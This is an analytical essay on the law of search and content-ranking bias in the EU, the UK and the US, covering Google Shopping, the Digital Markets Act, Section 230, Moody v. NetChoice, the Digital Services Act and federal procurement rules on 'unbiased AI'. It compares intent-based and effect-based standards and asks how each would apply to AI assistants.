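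To measure the effect on traffic, the Commission first established how much a result's position matters. The ten results on the first page received about 95% of all clicks on unpaid results, and the top result on the second page received about 1%. Relevance did not fully explain this, because the same result lost about half its clicks when it moved from first place to third. The Commission then checked where the services appeared, using data from about 1.7 billion searches, and found that even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, on page four. Finally, it compared traffic over time. Visits to Google's service grew 45-fold in Britain and 35-fold in Germany after the conduct began there, while some rivals' traffic suddenly fell by 85% in Britain and up to 92% in Germany after demotions.

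A comparison over time may reflect other changes as well. Google argued that the Commission should have estimated what traffic would have been without the conduct. The EU's courts held that the Commission may prove causation with a range of evidence and need not make that estimate in every case. They also treated the promotion and the demotion as one course of conduct, so Google could not defend itself by isolating the effect of either. On 10 September 2024 the Court of Justice (2024), the EU's highest court, dismissed Google's final appeal and left the fine in place.

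The Commission did not have to show that Google meant to exclude anyone. EU law treats abuse of a dominant position as an objective matter, so a company's intentions can be evidence but need not be proved. The Commission cited a 2006 document in which someone at Google wrote that its first shopping service, Froogle, "simply doesn't work", to show that the service had performed poorly before Google promoted it. Intention mattered directly only to the penalty. When the General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld the fine in 2021, it took into account that Google had acted intentionally rather than carelessly.

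An effect standard can also protect a defendant. The General Court threw out the Commission's finding that Google had harmed competition among general search engines, because the Commission had not shown even a potential effect there. *Google Shopping*, a commentary by the law firm Stibbe, explains that whether self-preferencing is unlawful depends on the conduct, the market and the effects in each case. The General Court found Google's conduct abnormal because the value of a general search engine lies in its openness to other people's content. That finding largely serves the purpose that a finding of bad intent would serve elsewhere, since it separates unfair harm to rivals from the harm that any successful competitor causes.

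The two inquiries covered different countries and periods, so the legal standard alone may not explain the opposite verdicts. But the authorities clearly disagreed about how much weight to give a plausible improvement. The FTC treated it as close to decisive, while in Europe Google had to show gains that made up for the harm, and the courts found that it had not.

American law also requires proof of an effect, which is harm to competition as a whole. In August 2023 Judge Amit Mehta rejected the states' claim that Google had harmed competition by limiting the visibility of specialised websites. The claim failed because the states had no evidence of that harm in the markets at issue, and Google's motives did not decide it. It was part of the antitrust case that Google later lost over its contracts to be the default search engine.

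### Rules that require proof of neither

According to *Discriminatory Leveraging Plus*, a scholarly analysis of the *Google Shopping* case, almost fourteen years passed between the opening of the proceedings and the last judgment. The EU's Digital Markets Act is meant to be quicker. It applies to companies that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", firms whose platforms connect many businesses with their customers. Under Article 6(5), a gatekeeper "shall not treat more favourably, in ranking" its own services than similar services from others, and it must rank on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions.

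In July 2026 the Commission found that Google had broken this rule and fined it €460 million. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*, a trade-press account of the 153-page decision, describes the Commission's test. Google breaks the rule if it offers a service distinct from search, also ranks similar services from other companies, and treats its own more favourably.

One of the nine services was a set of simple games. When a user searches for "play solitaire", Google shows a playable game in a box. Google makes the game itself instead of finding it on the web, so the game is a service distinct from search. Other websites that offer solitaire get no comparable box. This unequal treatment is enough for a breach, and the Commission does not have to count the players those websites lost.

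Google objected that the Commission had no evidence that anyone was harmed. The Commission answered that it had no duty to investigate harm, even when deciding how serious the breach was. It also did not have to define a market or show that users regarded two services as substitutes, because it judged similarity by what the services do. The Act has no general defence for a favoured design that is better for users, so the argument that persuaded the FTC would not excuse a breach. Google's state of mind mattered to the fine, as it had in *Google Shopping*. The Commission concluded that Google had been at least negligent, since it "could not have been unaware" that its conduct broke the rule.

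A regulator can apply such a rule faster, but it may prohibit a design that users like. Google can comply by giving similar services the same prominence as its own or by no longer displaying its own prominently. It rolled out changes in September 2026 and warned that they made search worse. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* that every figure behind the warning comes from Google. Industry bodies, including rail, airline and hospitality associations, welcomed the decision in a *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) but said it was still unresolved how compliance would work in practice.

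The decision does not cover AI-generated answers. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to AI Overviews, the summaries above many search results, and to AI Mode, a conversational form of search. The Commission was still discussing these proposals with Google when it announced the fine. Much depends on whether an AI summary is a separate service or a new form of search result. Google points out that the Act's definition of search results includes direct answers. The Commission accepts that results can take any format, but looks at what a feature lets people do. On that reasoning, a summary of several web pages might be ordinary search, while one that lets a user filter and compare hotels looks more like the units the Commission condemned. PPC Land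 reports that a Frankfurt court read "separate product" narrowly in a case about AI Overviews, but recognised that the question remains open.

On 17 June 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed a fair-ranking requirement on Google's search service, which comes into force on 17 December 2026. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* expressly includes unpaid results within AI Overviews and AI Mode. The requirement does not cover other companies' assistants or Gemini, Google's separate assistant, which the CMA left out when it designated Google's search service for regulation in October 2025.

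The requirement forbids Google to take certain facts into account when it ranks a publisher:

- whether the publisher advertises on Google or has another commercial arrangement with it;
- whether the publisher has opted out of letting Google use its content for AI features;
- whether the publisher has exercised legal rights against Google.

Google must also apply the same objective criteria to its own services and to equivalent services from others, with a limited exemption of up to six months for new features. The list resembles disparate treatment more than disparate impact, because it concerns the reasons for a decision. But the CMA would not have to prove that Google wanted to punish anyone. A ranking that used a publisher's advertising account as one signal among hundreds would break the rule even if an engineer had added it because it predicted clicks.

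The CMA first proposed giving effects a larger role. Google would have had to investigate and publish a report if complaints suggested that a ranking policy was damaging a British market. Google objected, and the CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) explains that the regulator came to agree that it was better placed than Google to assess markets. Under the final version, Google must pass on the feedback to the CMA if at least 50 publishers complain about a significant change within 30 business days. The CMA may then discuss ways to reduce the harm, but it does not intend to second-guess the aim of the change, and harmful effects alone do not put Google in breach.

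Several companies asked the CMA to define "objective", and some wanted criteria that outsiders could verify. The CMA decided that the word's plain meaning was clear enough. The difficulty Grimmelmann raised remains, because "number of links from other sites" is an objective criterion that still favours famous brands.

### American courts and ranking as opinion

In the United States, a search engine can also defend its ranking as free speech. Search King, an Oklahoma company, placed adverts on other people's websites and depended on PageRank, Google's score out of ten for a page's importance. In 2002 Google cut Search King's score from 8 to 4, and Search King sued for interference with its contracts. It alleged that Google had acted deliberately and maliciously after learning that Search King was making money from highly ranked sites.

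In *Search King v. Google* (2003), a federal court dismissed Search King's claim over its lowered PageRank without needing to decide whether Google had acted with malice. The court reasoned that the Constitution protected a PageRank because it is an opinion about a website's significance, which nobody could prove false. Under Oklahoma law, protected speech could not be the wrongful act that the claim required, even when "motivated by hatred or ill will".

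In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), eight New York writers and video producers who promoted democracy in China sued the Chinese search company Baidu. They alleged that it had discriminated against them for their political views by conspiring with the Chinese government to keep their work out of search results shown in the United States. Judge Jesse Furman, in a federal court in New York, assumed the allegation was true and still dismissed the case. He reasoned that if Baidu had deliberately designed its algorithm to favour some political opinions, it had done what a newspaper editor does when choosing which articles to print. He added that dissatisfied users could easily turn to another search engine.

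The plaintiffs' best evidence of intent would have strengthened Baidu's defence, because an engine that buried the same articles by accident would have a weaker claim to be exercising editorial judgment. Judge Furman left open whether the Constitution protects every search result. Both rulings came from trial courts and do not bind other judges, but the Supreme Court has since recognised some social-media curation as expression in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).

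Grimmelmann proposed a middle position in a later article, *Speech Engines* (2014). He compared a search engine to an adviser, who may hold any opinion but must give the client an honest one. He argued that the law should step in when a search company knowingly ranks results in a way it does not believe will serve the user. This is still an intent standard, but it concerns dishonesty towards users rather than hostility towards competitors. Even if Google disliked Search King, the test would protect it if it sincerely believed that Search King's business was spoiling the results. Google's internal documents would be the main evidence of what it believed.

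### From ten links to one answer

An investigator can record the position of a site that Google demotes to page four, but an assistant that gives one answer either mentions a source or leaves it out. The nearest equivalent to position is a mention rate, the share of relevant questions for which the assistant names a particular service. Suppose Google's assistant names Google Flights in 90 of 100 questions about booking a flight and names a rival in 20. Edelman and Lockwood's method would compare those figures with the answers of other companies' assistants. If the others name Google Flights in only 40 of the same questions, the gap would need an explanation. The comparison is less reliable for assistants than for search engines, because assistants are trained on much of the same web text and may all favor famous names.

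For AI assistants, traffic is a poorer measure of unequal treatment than it was in *Google Shopping*. A user who has read a full answer has less reason to visit any website, so a publisher may lose most of its visitors even if the assistant treats every publisher alike. An investigator would have to show that one publisher lost more than comparable ones did.

The Commission's experiment with position carries over better to AI filtering. It changed where a result appeared but not the result itself, much as Khan and colleagues changed only the outlet's name on a news story. Such a test can reveal unequal treatment without anyone deciding what the ideal answer would be. It does not show why the treatment is unequal, but under a rule like Article 6(5) that would not matter.

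The British list of forbidden considerations would also suit AI assistants, since some developers have paid publishers for the use of their articles. A rule could forbid an assistant to favor a publisher because of such a contract. Outsiders would struggle to detect a breach, because publishers with contracts also tend to be large and well known, so an assistant might cite them often anyway. In search, the CMA receives periodic compliance reports from Google, which help it detect breaches.

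Equal prominence is hard to provide in a single answer. Google can add another box to a page, but an assistant that had to name every flight-booking site would have to give a list instead. A rule that applied only when the assistant recommended its own company's service would be easier to follow.

In the United States, the developer of an AI assistant could rely on *Search King* to defend a hotel recommendation, because nobody can prove that a hotel is not the best choice. The court's reasoning does not cover false statements of fact, because a claimant can disprove them. Omissions are harder to classify, because which facts an answer should include is partly a matter of opinion.

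Self-preferencing rules also depend on the company having its own service to compare with rivals' services. An assistant that refuses questions about abortion or leaves out a fact about Taiwan is usually not promoting a product. An investigator can still test whether it treats two sides of a dispute alike, but has to decide which questions from each side are equivalent, and there may be no neutral answer to compare the assistant's answers with.

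## Content moderation law: motive in the United States, risk in the European Union

Social networks faced complaints of political bias long before AI assistants did. Their staff and software moderate content by removing, hiding, labeling or demoting some posts, and the affected users often suspect that the company dislikes their opinions. American law has mostly dealt with these complaints through rules about motive or viewpoint. The European Union instead requires the largest services to assess and reduce the harm they may cause.

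### The "good faith" condition in Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from many lawsuits over content. Congress wrote it partly to undo *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995). Prodigy removed offensive messages from its message boards, and a New York court reasoned that this control made the company a publisher, which could be liable for a user's libel. Four years earlier, a federal court had treated CompuServe, which exercised no such control, more like a newsstand. A company that filtered therefore faced more legal risk than one that let everything through.

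Congress responded with two protections. Under Section 230(c)(1), a court may not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Section 230(c)(2)(A) protects a service that voluntarily and "in good faith" restricts access to material it "considers to be" obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". This test depends more on the service's own opinion of the material than on a judge's.

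The statute does not define good faith. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* collects trial courts' interpretations of the term, most of which concern the service's real reason for acting. In one case, Google removed a search optimisation company's websites from its search results, calling them spam. The company said Google wanted to stop it from cutting into Google's revenue, and the judge found enough evidence of that motive to let the case continue. Another judge thought a service might have acted in bad faith because it ignored repeated requests for an explanation. But a mistake may not be bad faith, and one court suggested that enforcing a policy selectively would not be enough by itself.

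Services can often avoid the good-faith condition in Section 230(c)(2)(A) because many courts also protect removals under Section 230(c)(1), which does not mention good faith. A social network that deletes a post out of spite may therefore be immune under (c)(1) even if it is not under (c)(2)(A).

An assistant's developer would find (c)(1) harder to use, because it covers only information that someone else provided and an assistant writes its own answers. The law professor Eric Goldman argues in *Court Blows Up Gmail’s Section 230 Protection* that (c)(2)(A) is meant for services that are also authors of the content in dispute. On that reading, a developer might invoke it when a publisher complains that an assistant blocked its articles, and the developer's motive would then matter. It is unclear whether a judge would accept this.

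### A spam filter accused of political bias

The Republican National Committee (RNC) tested the good faith condition when it sued Google in October 2022. It alleged that Gmail sent nearly all its emails to spam at the end of each month, when it usually raised the most money. It also cited researchers at North Carolina State University, who had found that Gmail marked 67.6% of Republican campaign emails as spam, compared with 8.2% of Democratic ones. This means 32.4% of Republican emails and 91.8% of Democratic ones got through, an impact ratio of about 0.35, far below the four-fifths mark used in disparate impact law.

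The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed the case in its *Order* (2023), but called the question of good faith relatively close. The judge accepted the study as some evidence of bad faith but found it insufficient for three reasons. The researchers had no reason to think that the bias was deliberate. They found that Outlook and Yahoo were biased in the other direction, though less strongly. Gmail's filter also reacted faster than the others to what users did with their emails, which made user behaviour a more plausible cause than political hostility.

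The RNC had run its own test, sending two groups of users emails with the same text and sender but different links to its donation page. One version reached inboxes at a normal rate, and the other went almost entirely to spam. The RNC conceded that this suggested Gmail was not filtering the emails based on their message.

In its revised complaint, the RNC added that the problem had stopped once it sued. In July 2024 the same judge found this suspicious enough to make bad faith plausible, so Section 230(c)(2)(A) could not end the case at that stage. The RNC still lost, because California's civil rights law does not cover political affiliation and the state's unfair competition law protects consumers. The judge thought that a few emails in the wrong folder did not seriously injure Gmail's users.

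A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in January 2026, without relying on Section 230. Bloomberg Law's *Google's Win in RNC's Spam Email Case Upheld by 9th Cir* (2026) reports the court's ruling that Google is not a "common carrier" under California law, meaning a business, such as an airline, that has to serve everyone. Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* (2026) explains that the RNC also had no standing under the civil rights law because it was not a Gmail user. Goldman is scornful of the lawsuit and thinks Republican emails may simply have looked more like spam.

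If a complainant proves that a company acted in bad faith, this only removes a defence. The complainant must still show that the filtering broke a law, and no federal law forbids a private company to filter by political opinion.

### The Texas and Florida laws

Texas and Florida tried to create such laws in 2021. Texas's House Bill 20 (HB 20) forbids social networks with more than 50 million monthly users to "censor" a user or a post because of viewpoint. Censoring includes deleting a post, demoting it or cutting off its advertising income. At the Supreme Court, the state's lawyer said that a platform could remove every post about Al-Qaeda, but could not remove only the posts in favour of it.

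Under HB 20, whether a removal is legal depends on the reason for it, but the law does not require proof of hostility. A platform that deletes posts discouraging vaccination has removed them because of their viewpoint, even if its only aim is to protect public health. A platform that banned all discussion of vaccines would comply, although its users would learn less.

Florida's Senate Bill 7072 (SB 7072) covers companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue or 100 million monthly users, and its definition of a social media platform includes search engines. Platforms must apply their own standards "in a consistent manner". They may not demote posts by or about political candidates, or act against a news organisation because of what it publishes. The consistency rule is closer to an effect standard, because a user can point to two similar posts that were treated differently without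 having to show the platform's motive. Both states also require platforms to explain removals to the users affected.

### What *Moody v. NetChoice* held and what it suggested

Two trade associations, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, challenged the Florida and Texas laws. One federal appeals court upheld an order blocking most of Florida's law. Another ruled for Texas, reasoning that moderation is "not speech." The U.S. Supreme Court set aside both decisions in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* in July 2024.

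The holding was narrow. The associations had challenged the laws as a whole, and such a challenge succeeds only if a law's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. A court therefore has to work out everything the law covers, including, for example, whether the Texas law applied to Gmail's filters, customer reviews on Etsy or private messages on Facebook. Neither appeals court had done this, so the justices sent the cases back.

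Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion also corrected what she regarded as serious errors in the Texas decision. Facebook and YouTube write standards for what they will carry and use them to remove and rank posts in their main feeds. Five justices regarded this as expression, like a newspaper editor's choice of opinion articles, even though the platforms carry nearly everything. In *Hurley* (1995), the Court had allowed the organisers of a Boston parade to exclude a gay and lesbian group, although the organisers let in almost everybody else.

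Justice Clarence Thomas objected that this discussion was unnecessary to the decision, and such remarks do not strictly bind lower courts. The majority also limited the discussion to the main feeds and was working from an incomplete record. It left open the status of feeds that merely give users more of what they have clicked on.

### Why changing the test would not save the laws

Texas wanted more conservative posts in the feeds because it thought the platforms were suppressing them. The majority wrote that a state may not alter private speech to achieve "its own vision of ideological balance". Texas's interest failed even the less demanding of the two usual constitutional tests, which requires a law to serve a substantial interest "unrelated to the suppression of free expression".

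Texas could redraft HB 20 as an effect standard that, for example, prohibited platforms from removing conservative posts at more than 1.25 times the rate of liberal ones, whatever their reasons. A platform that exceeded the limit would have to restore posts it had rejected or delete posts it wanted to keep, so the state would still be overriding its editorial choices. Officials would also have to decide which posts were conservative and what share of removals was fair. The law would still have the aim that the majority objected to.

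American courts therefore use an intent test, but they apply it to the legislature. In *Turner* (1997), the Court upheld a law that made cable companies carry local television stations. It also overrode a company's choice of what to transmit, but Congress had passed it to keep local broadcasters in business, not to change the balance of opinion. The *Moody* majority named competition law as one permissible way to protect the public's access to information. A rule against a search engine favouring its own shopping service would probably have a better chance of being upheld in an American court than a rule against favouring one political party.

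The main counterargument is that a few companies control much of the space in which people argue about politics. Texas's defenders say that a state may treat these companies as common carriers, like railways, which cannot turn away passengers for their opinions. Thomas urged the lower courts to keep considering that doctrine. The majority replied by citing *Tornillo* (1974), in which the Court acknowledged the complaint that a few media empires could manipulate opinion but still struck down a law giving candidates a right of reply in newspapers. *Tornillo* is a strong precedent, but a newspaper writes or commissions most of what it prints, whereas Facebook publishes billions of posts that nobody there has read.

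### The cases since 2024

The appeals court returned the Texas case to a trial judge in late 2024 to establish which activities the law covers, according to Law360's *5th Circuit Remands For Lower Court Review Of Social Media Moderation Law* (2024). The associations were still filing arguments on that question in August 2025, according to the timeline in CCIA's *Litigation to Protect Online Speech*.

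In June 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida sent Florida's case to trial, declining to rule for either side in its *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Robert Hinkle found that the law is unconstitutional in a substantial number of its applications, but that the evidence did not yet show whether those outweigh the rest. Florida had argued that the First Amendment does not apply because algorithms choose the posts. Hinkle rejected this because people write the standards that the algorithms carry out, and he ruled that the First Amendment covers a mixture of human and automated choices, including choices made with AI. However, he thought a platform that mostly shows people whatever keeps them online might be subject to more regulation.

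He also doubted that Florida's consistency rule was clear enough to enforce. He wrote that consistency is "often in the eye of the beholder" and that a platform could face severe penalties because a jury disagreed with it.

### Does the First Amendment protect AI output?

*Moody* and the Florida ruling concern companies that select other people's posts. An assistant composes new text, which courts have gone less far in protecting. In *Zhang v. Baidu*, the court treated search rankings as editorial judgment, but those were also selections. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot after her son's suicide, and the company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. A federal trial judge in Florida was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the words were speech, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech.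 xAI's suit against Colorado might have produced a ruling on the developer's own rights, but the court paused the case before deciding.

The case for constitutional protection of AI answers rests on the rules people write to shape them. OpenAI trains its models to follow its Model Spec, much as Facebook builds software to apply its standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in her *Moody* concurrence that if people decide to remove posts promoting a candidate, the Constitution protects that choice even when an algorithm deletes the posts. A system prompt telling an assistant never to praise a candidate looks similar.

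Barrett also gave the best argument on the other side. She imagined owners who "hand the reins to an AI tool" and tell it to remove hateful content. If a language model decides what is hateful, she asked, has any human chosen to exclude a particular view? The question is even harder for an assistant's answers, since its developer has usually never considered the sentence in dispute. Her reasoning implies that First Amendment protection might be strongest for deliberate bias and weakest for accidental bias. If so, the state could more easily regulate a training-data filter that unintentionally removes text about transgender people than a developer's deliberate decision to remove it. But a rule meant to balance political opinions would still have the purpose that the majority rejected, and users' right to receive the answers could be enough for the First Amendment to apply.

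Some federal appeals courts had protected recommendation algorithms, but in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another relied on *Moody* to treat TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech, and for that reason denied it the protection of Section 230(c)(1). A developer that successfully claims an assistant's answers as its own speech would similarly find it harder to disclaim responsibility when an answer defames someone.

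### What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. It sets rules for every online intermediary and stricter ones for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission can fine those services up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

Article 14 applies to services of every size. They must explain in their terms how they restrict what users provide, including any use of algorithms, and must apply those restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner" with due regard to users' fundamental rights. A careless, excessive or uneven removal can breach the article, and the user does not have to show political hostility. The article fits assistants poorly, however, because it concerns information that users provide. It could cover a service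 that blocks a prompt, but it does not obviously cover a fact left out of an answer, since the user never supplied it.

Article 34 is broader in that respect but applies only to the very large services. At least once a year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks, each must assess the risks arising from its design, its operation and the ways people use it. The first kind of risk is the spread of illegal content. For the others, the company must consider "any actual or foreseeable negative effects" on:

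- fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and media pluralism;
- civic discourse, elections and public security;
- public health, children, gender-based violence and people's physical and mental well-being.

Foresight was not enough for fault in *Feeney*, but Article 34 covers "foreseeable" harm, so the company has to anticipate it. Because Article 34 also lists freedom of expression, the company has to consider what it wrongly removes as well as what it wrongly leaves up.

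Article 35 then requires a large service to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it finds, which may include changing its algorithms or its moderation. The service has to look for less harmful alternatives before anyone complains, whereas in an American impact claim the claimant has to identify one. The company is at fault if it failed to assess a harmful effect properly or responded inadequately, not merely because the effect occurred. The DSA therefore considers effects broadly but judges the company by whether it acted reasonably.

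Article 37 of the DSA requires an independent audit every year to check compliance. The auditor must get access to all relevant data and premises, and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month from receiving the auditor's recommendations to report how it will carry them out or justify not doing so. The company chooses and pays its auditor, which is a weakness, although the DSA restricts the other work an auditor may do for it.

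Under Article 40, regulators can demand data and an explanation of how an algorithm works. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study the risks listed in Article 34, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025. Other qualifying researchers may collect publicly accessible data from the service.

Critics of the DSA can draw on both *Moody* and Judge Hinkle. "Negative effects on civic discourse" is much vaguer than "consistent", and a regulator that decides whether a company has done enough for civic discourse may end up judging opinions. Defenders can reply that the company makes the first assessment and that Article 35 requires it to consider how its measures affect fundamental rights. That is a real safeguard, but a company facing a 6% fine may still remove lawful posts to be safe.

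### Audits, enforcement and ChatGPT

The large platforms published their first DSA audits in late 2024. Auditors checked each obligation separately, including whether the terms were clear, whether users could report illegal content and whether the company had carried out its risk assessment. They did not measure whether a platform's moderation favoured one political side.

The Commission also avoided that question in its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025. The fine was for the misleading design of X's blue checkmarks, shortcomings in its public archive of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers' access to data. A regulator can establish such breaches without deciding what a fair feed would look like. Other investigations concern content more directly. The Commission opened one into TikTok in December 2024 over risks to elections, after Romania annulled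 the first round of its presidential vote. In January 2026 it opened another into whether X had properly assessed the risks of building Grok into its platform, particularly the spread of sexualised images.

Grok came under scrutiny as a feature of X, whereas ChatGPT now falls under the DSA in its own right. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first generative AI service in the strictest tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU and has until the end of December 2026 to comply.

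Lawyers had disagreed over whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links is a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it is, because the definition should follow what the service does for its users. The Commission said it designated ChatGPT as a search engine because the service responds to users' questions, including by searching the web, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*.

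The user figure counts only people who use ChatGPT's search function, and many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function might still count as one of the "related systems" that a risk assessment must cover. They also think the assessment should examine how ChatGPT chooses its sources, because Article 34 lists media pluralism. If the Commission takes a narrower view, the assessment could exclude a slanted answer that ChatGPT writes without searching, even though it would cover the same answer with links.

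Researchers could gain the most from the designation. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites, and OpenAI will have to give researchers the same kind of access.

### One filter under both systems

Suppose a large social network uses a filter like Gmail's on its main feed, and the filter hides 67.6% of one party's campaign posts and 8.2% of its rival's. The network says the filter learns from posts that users mark as spam.

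| Rule | What a complainant must show | What the gap proves |
|---|---|---|
| Section 230(c)(2)(A) | Bad faith, and a breach of some other law | Some evidence of bad faith, but not enough alone |
| Texas HB 20 | The network hid the posts because of their viewpoint | Grounds for suspicion, unless spam-like features explain it |
| Florida SB 7072 | The network applied its own standards inconsistently | Little, unless similar posts fared differently |
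| DSA Article 14 | The restriction was not diligent, objective and proportionate | Useful support, but the user's own posts matter most |
| DSA Articles 34 and 35 | The network did not properly assess the risk or reasonably reduce it | A strong reason to investigate, but not a breach in itself |

In the United States, the party would need evidence of the network's reasons, such as internal messages, which it might not get unless its complaint survived an early motion to dismiss. Texas and Florida laws would make the claim easier, but court orders have so far blocked the relevant provisions. The network would also argue that its feed is protected expression, and *Moody* suggests that it would win.

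In the EU the party could challenge the removal of particular posts through the network's own complaints system, an independent dispute body or a national court. It would not usually bring a case about systemic risk itself, but it could send its figures to a regulator, and the Commission would investigate if it thought them serious enough. An audit report might already show whether the network had looked for such a gap.

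The network's explanation would have different consequences under US and EU law. Users' complaints are an innocent cause, and in California they helped defeat the claim of bad faith. Article 34 covers the way people use a service, including attempts to manipulate it, so the network would have to consider whether one party's supporters were marking the other's posts as spam and, if so, whether to give those reports less weight. The Commission might then have to say how large a gap is acceptable. The judge in California raised the same question about Gmail and noted that the RNC had offered no principle for answering it.

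## American rules that ask what an AI developer intended

Gmail's spam filter and Facebook's feed sort what other people write, while AI models generate text themselves. Since July 2025, American officials have also made or proposed rules about what these models write, and the rules mostly depend on what the developer intended. A presidential order sets conditions for the models that federal agencies buy. A Texas statute covers nearly every AI system that people in the state use. The FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, has proposed treating a hidden slant as deception.

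The same assistant can break one of these rules and comply with another. A developer that deliberately trained its assistant to leave out evidence against rent control would probably breach the federal buying rules unless users could easily find out, and the FTC's proposal unless the developer told them prominently. It would not breach the Texas Act.

### Conditions for federal buyers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. An executive order directs federal agencies, so this one affects developers only through contracts. That December, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply it in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025).

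One of the order's two principles, truth-seeking, is a test of a model's answers. Models "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information", must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. A model that gives a wrong death toll for a famine fails this test, whether the cause was a poor source, a random error or an engineer with an agenda.

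Ideological neutrality mainly concerns the developer. Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". That could describe an effect, though "manipulate" usually implies intent. The next sentence is explicit about intent, since developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user asks for such judgments or they are "readily accessible" to that user.

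A model may give a socialist's case for rent control if a user asks for one. A developer may also build in a judgment that users can readily find, but OMB does not explain what counts as readily accessible. A published system prompt might qualify, but an official who uses the model through an agency's own software may never learn that the prompt exists.

The neutrality principle mostly doesn't cover accidental slants. If nobody told the model to favour rent control, but the developer's paid raters happened to prefer answers that did, the developer would have encoded a judgment without intending to. The truth-seeking principle may not help either, because an answer can omit half the evidence and still contain only true statements. An agency could still complain that the answer lacked "objectivity", a word the memo doesn't define.

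The memo covers any large language model that an agency buys, however the agency uses or modifies it. National security systems are exempt, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. So is AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administration. When an agency wants to buy a model, it must ask the seller for:

- the acceptable use policy, which tells customers what they may and may not do with the model;
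- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer trained and tested it;
- guides for users, such as tutorials;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

Large developers already publish most of this, and little of it would reveal an intention. The optional requests go deeper. An agency may ask about:

- training steps that affect factual accuracy, and system prompts, especially those for questions on which the evidence conflicts;
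- the kinds of output that filters block, and the attempts testers have made to provoke biased answers;
- training done abroad, and any change made to comply with the rules of a government other than the federal one;
- the methods and results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics;
- tools for adding instructions, comparing models or showing an answer's sources;
- changes made by a seller that did not develop the model.

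The request about other governments' rules would cover changes made for Colorado or the European Union as well as for China. OMB advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as a model's weights. It does not mention the instructions given to raters, but an agency could probably ask for them as part of the training steps.

As a customer, an agency can act on what it learns without a court's permission. Its contract should make the principles a condition of payment, so that it can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. A vendor that corrects the breach can presumably keep its contract, even if the breach was deliberate.

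### The Energy Department's clause

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. In May, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) gave contracting officers a clause for contracts in which AI is a predominant part of the purchase. For now it exempts the management contracts under which outside organisations run the department's laboratories.

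The clause sets an effect standard, under which an AI system's "default behavior" must not "systematically favor or disfavor" a party, an ideology or a point of view. A contractor whose raters had accidentally taught the model to praise rent control could breach the clause while complying with the executive order's provision on intentional encoding. In addition to this test of behaviour, the clause requires contractors to ensure that default answers do not "intentionally embed partisan framing". Users can still ask explicitly for a particular perspective, but the clause contains no exception for judgments that users can readily find.

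The clause treats truthfulness more leniently than neutrality. The contractor warrants that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual answers, and it must take corrective measures if the department reports repeated errors. A single wrong answer would not normally be a breach. The department has in effect swapped the order's two tests, judging neutrality by results and truthfulness mainly by effort. The reason may be practical, since no supplier can promise that a model will never make a mistake.

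The contractor must supply evidence by testing for bias on question sets that the government approves, with paired prompts where feasible. It must recheck compliance every year and provide summaries on request. It must also warn the department before changing training data, safety policies or moderation settings in ways that are likely to affect accuracy or neutrality. If it does not fix a breach in time, the department can withhold payment or seek to end the contract.

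The neutrality wording, read strictly, conflicts with the demand for truth, because an accurate answer about vaccines and autism disadvantages the viewpoint that vaccines cause autism. The department would presumably not punish a contractor for that answer, but the clause has no exception for accurate answers.

Some of these terms address earlier criticism of the memo. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objected that vendors could evaluate their own models and that users' complaints would usually go to the vendor, which has an interest in dismissing them. Under the Energy Department's clause, the contractor still runs the tests, but the government approves the questions and can ask for summaries of the complaints.

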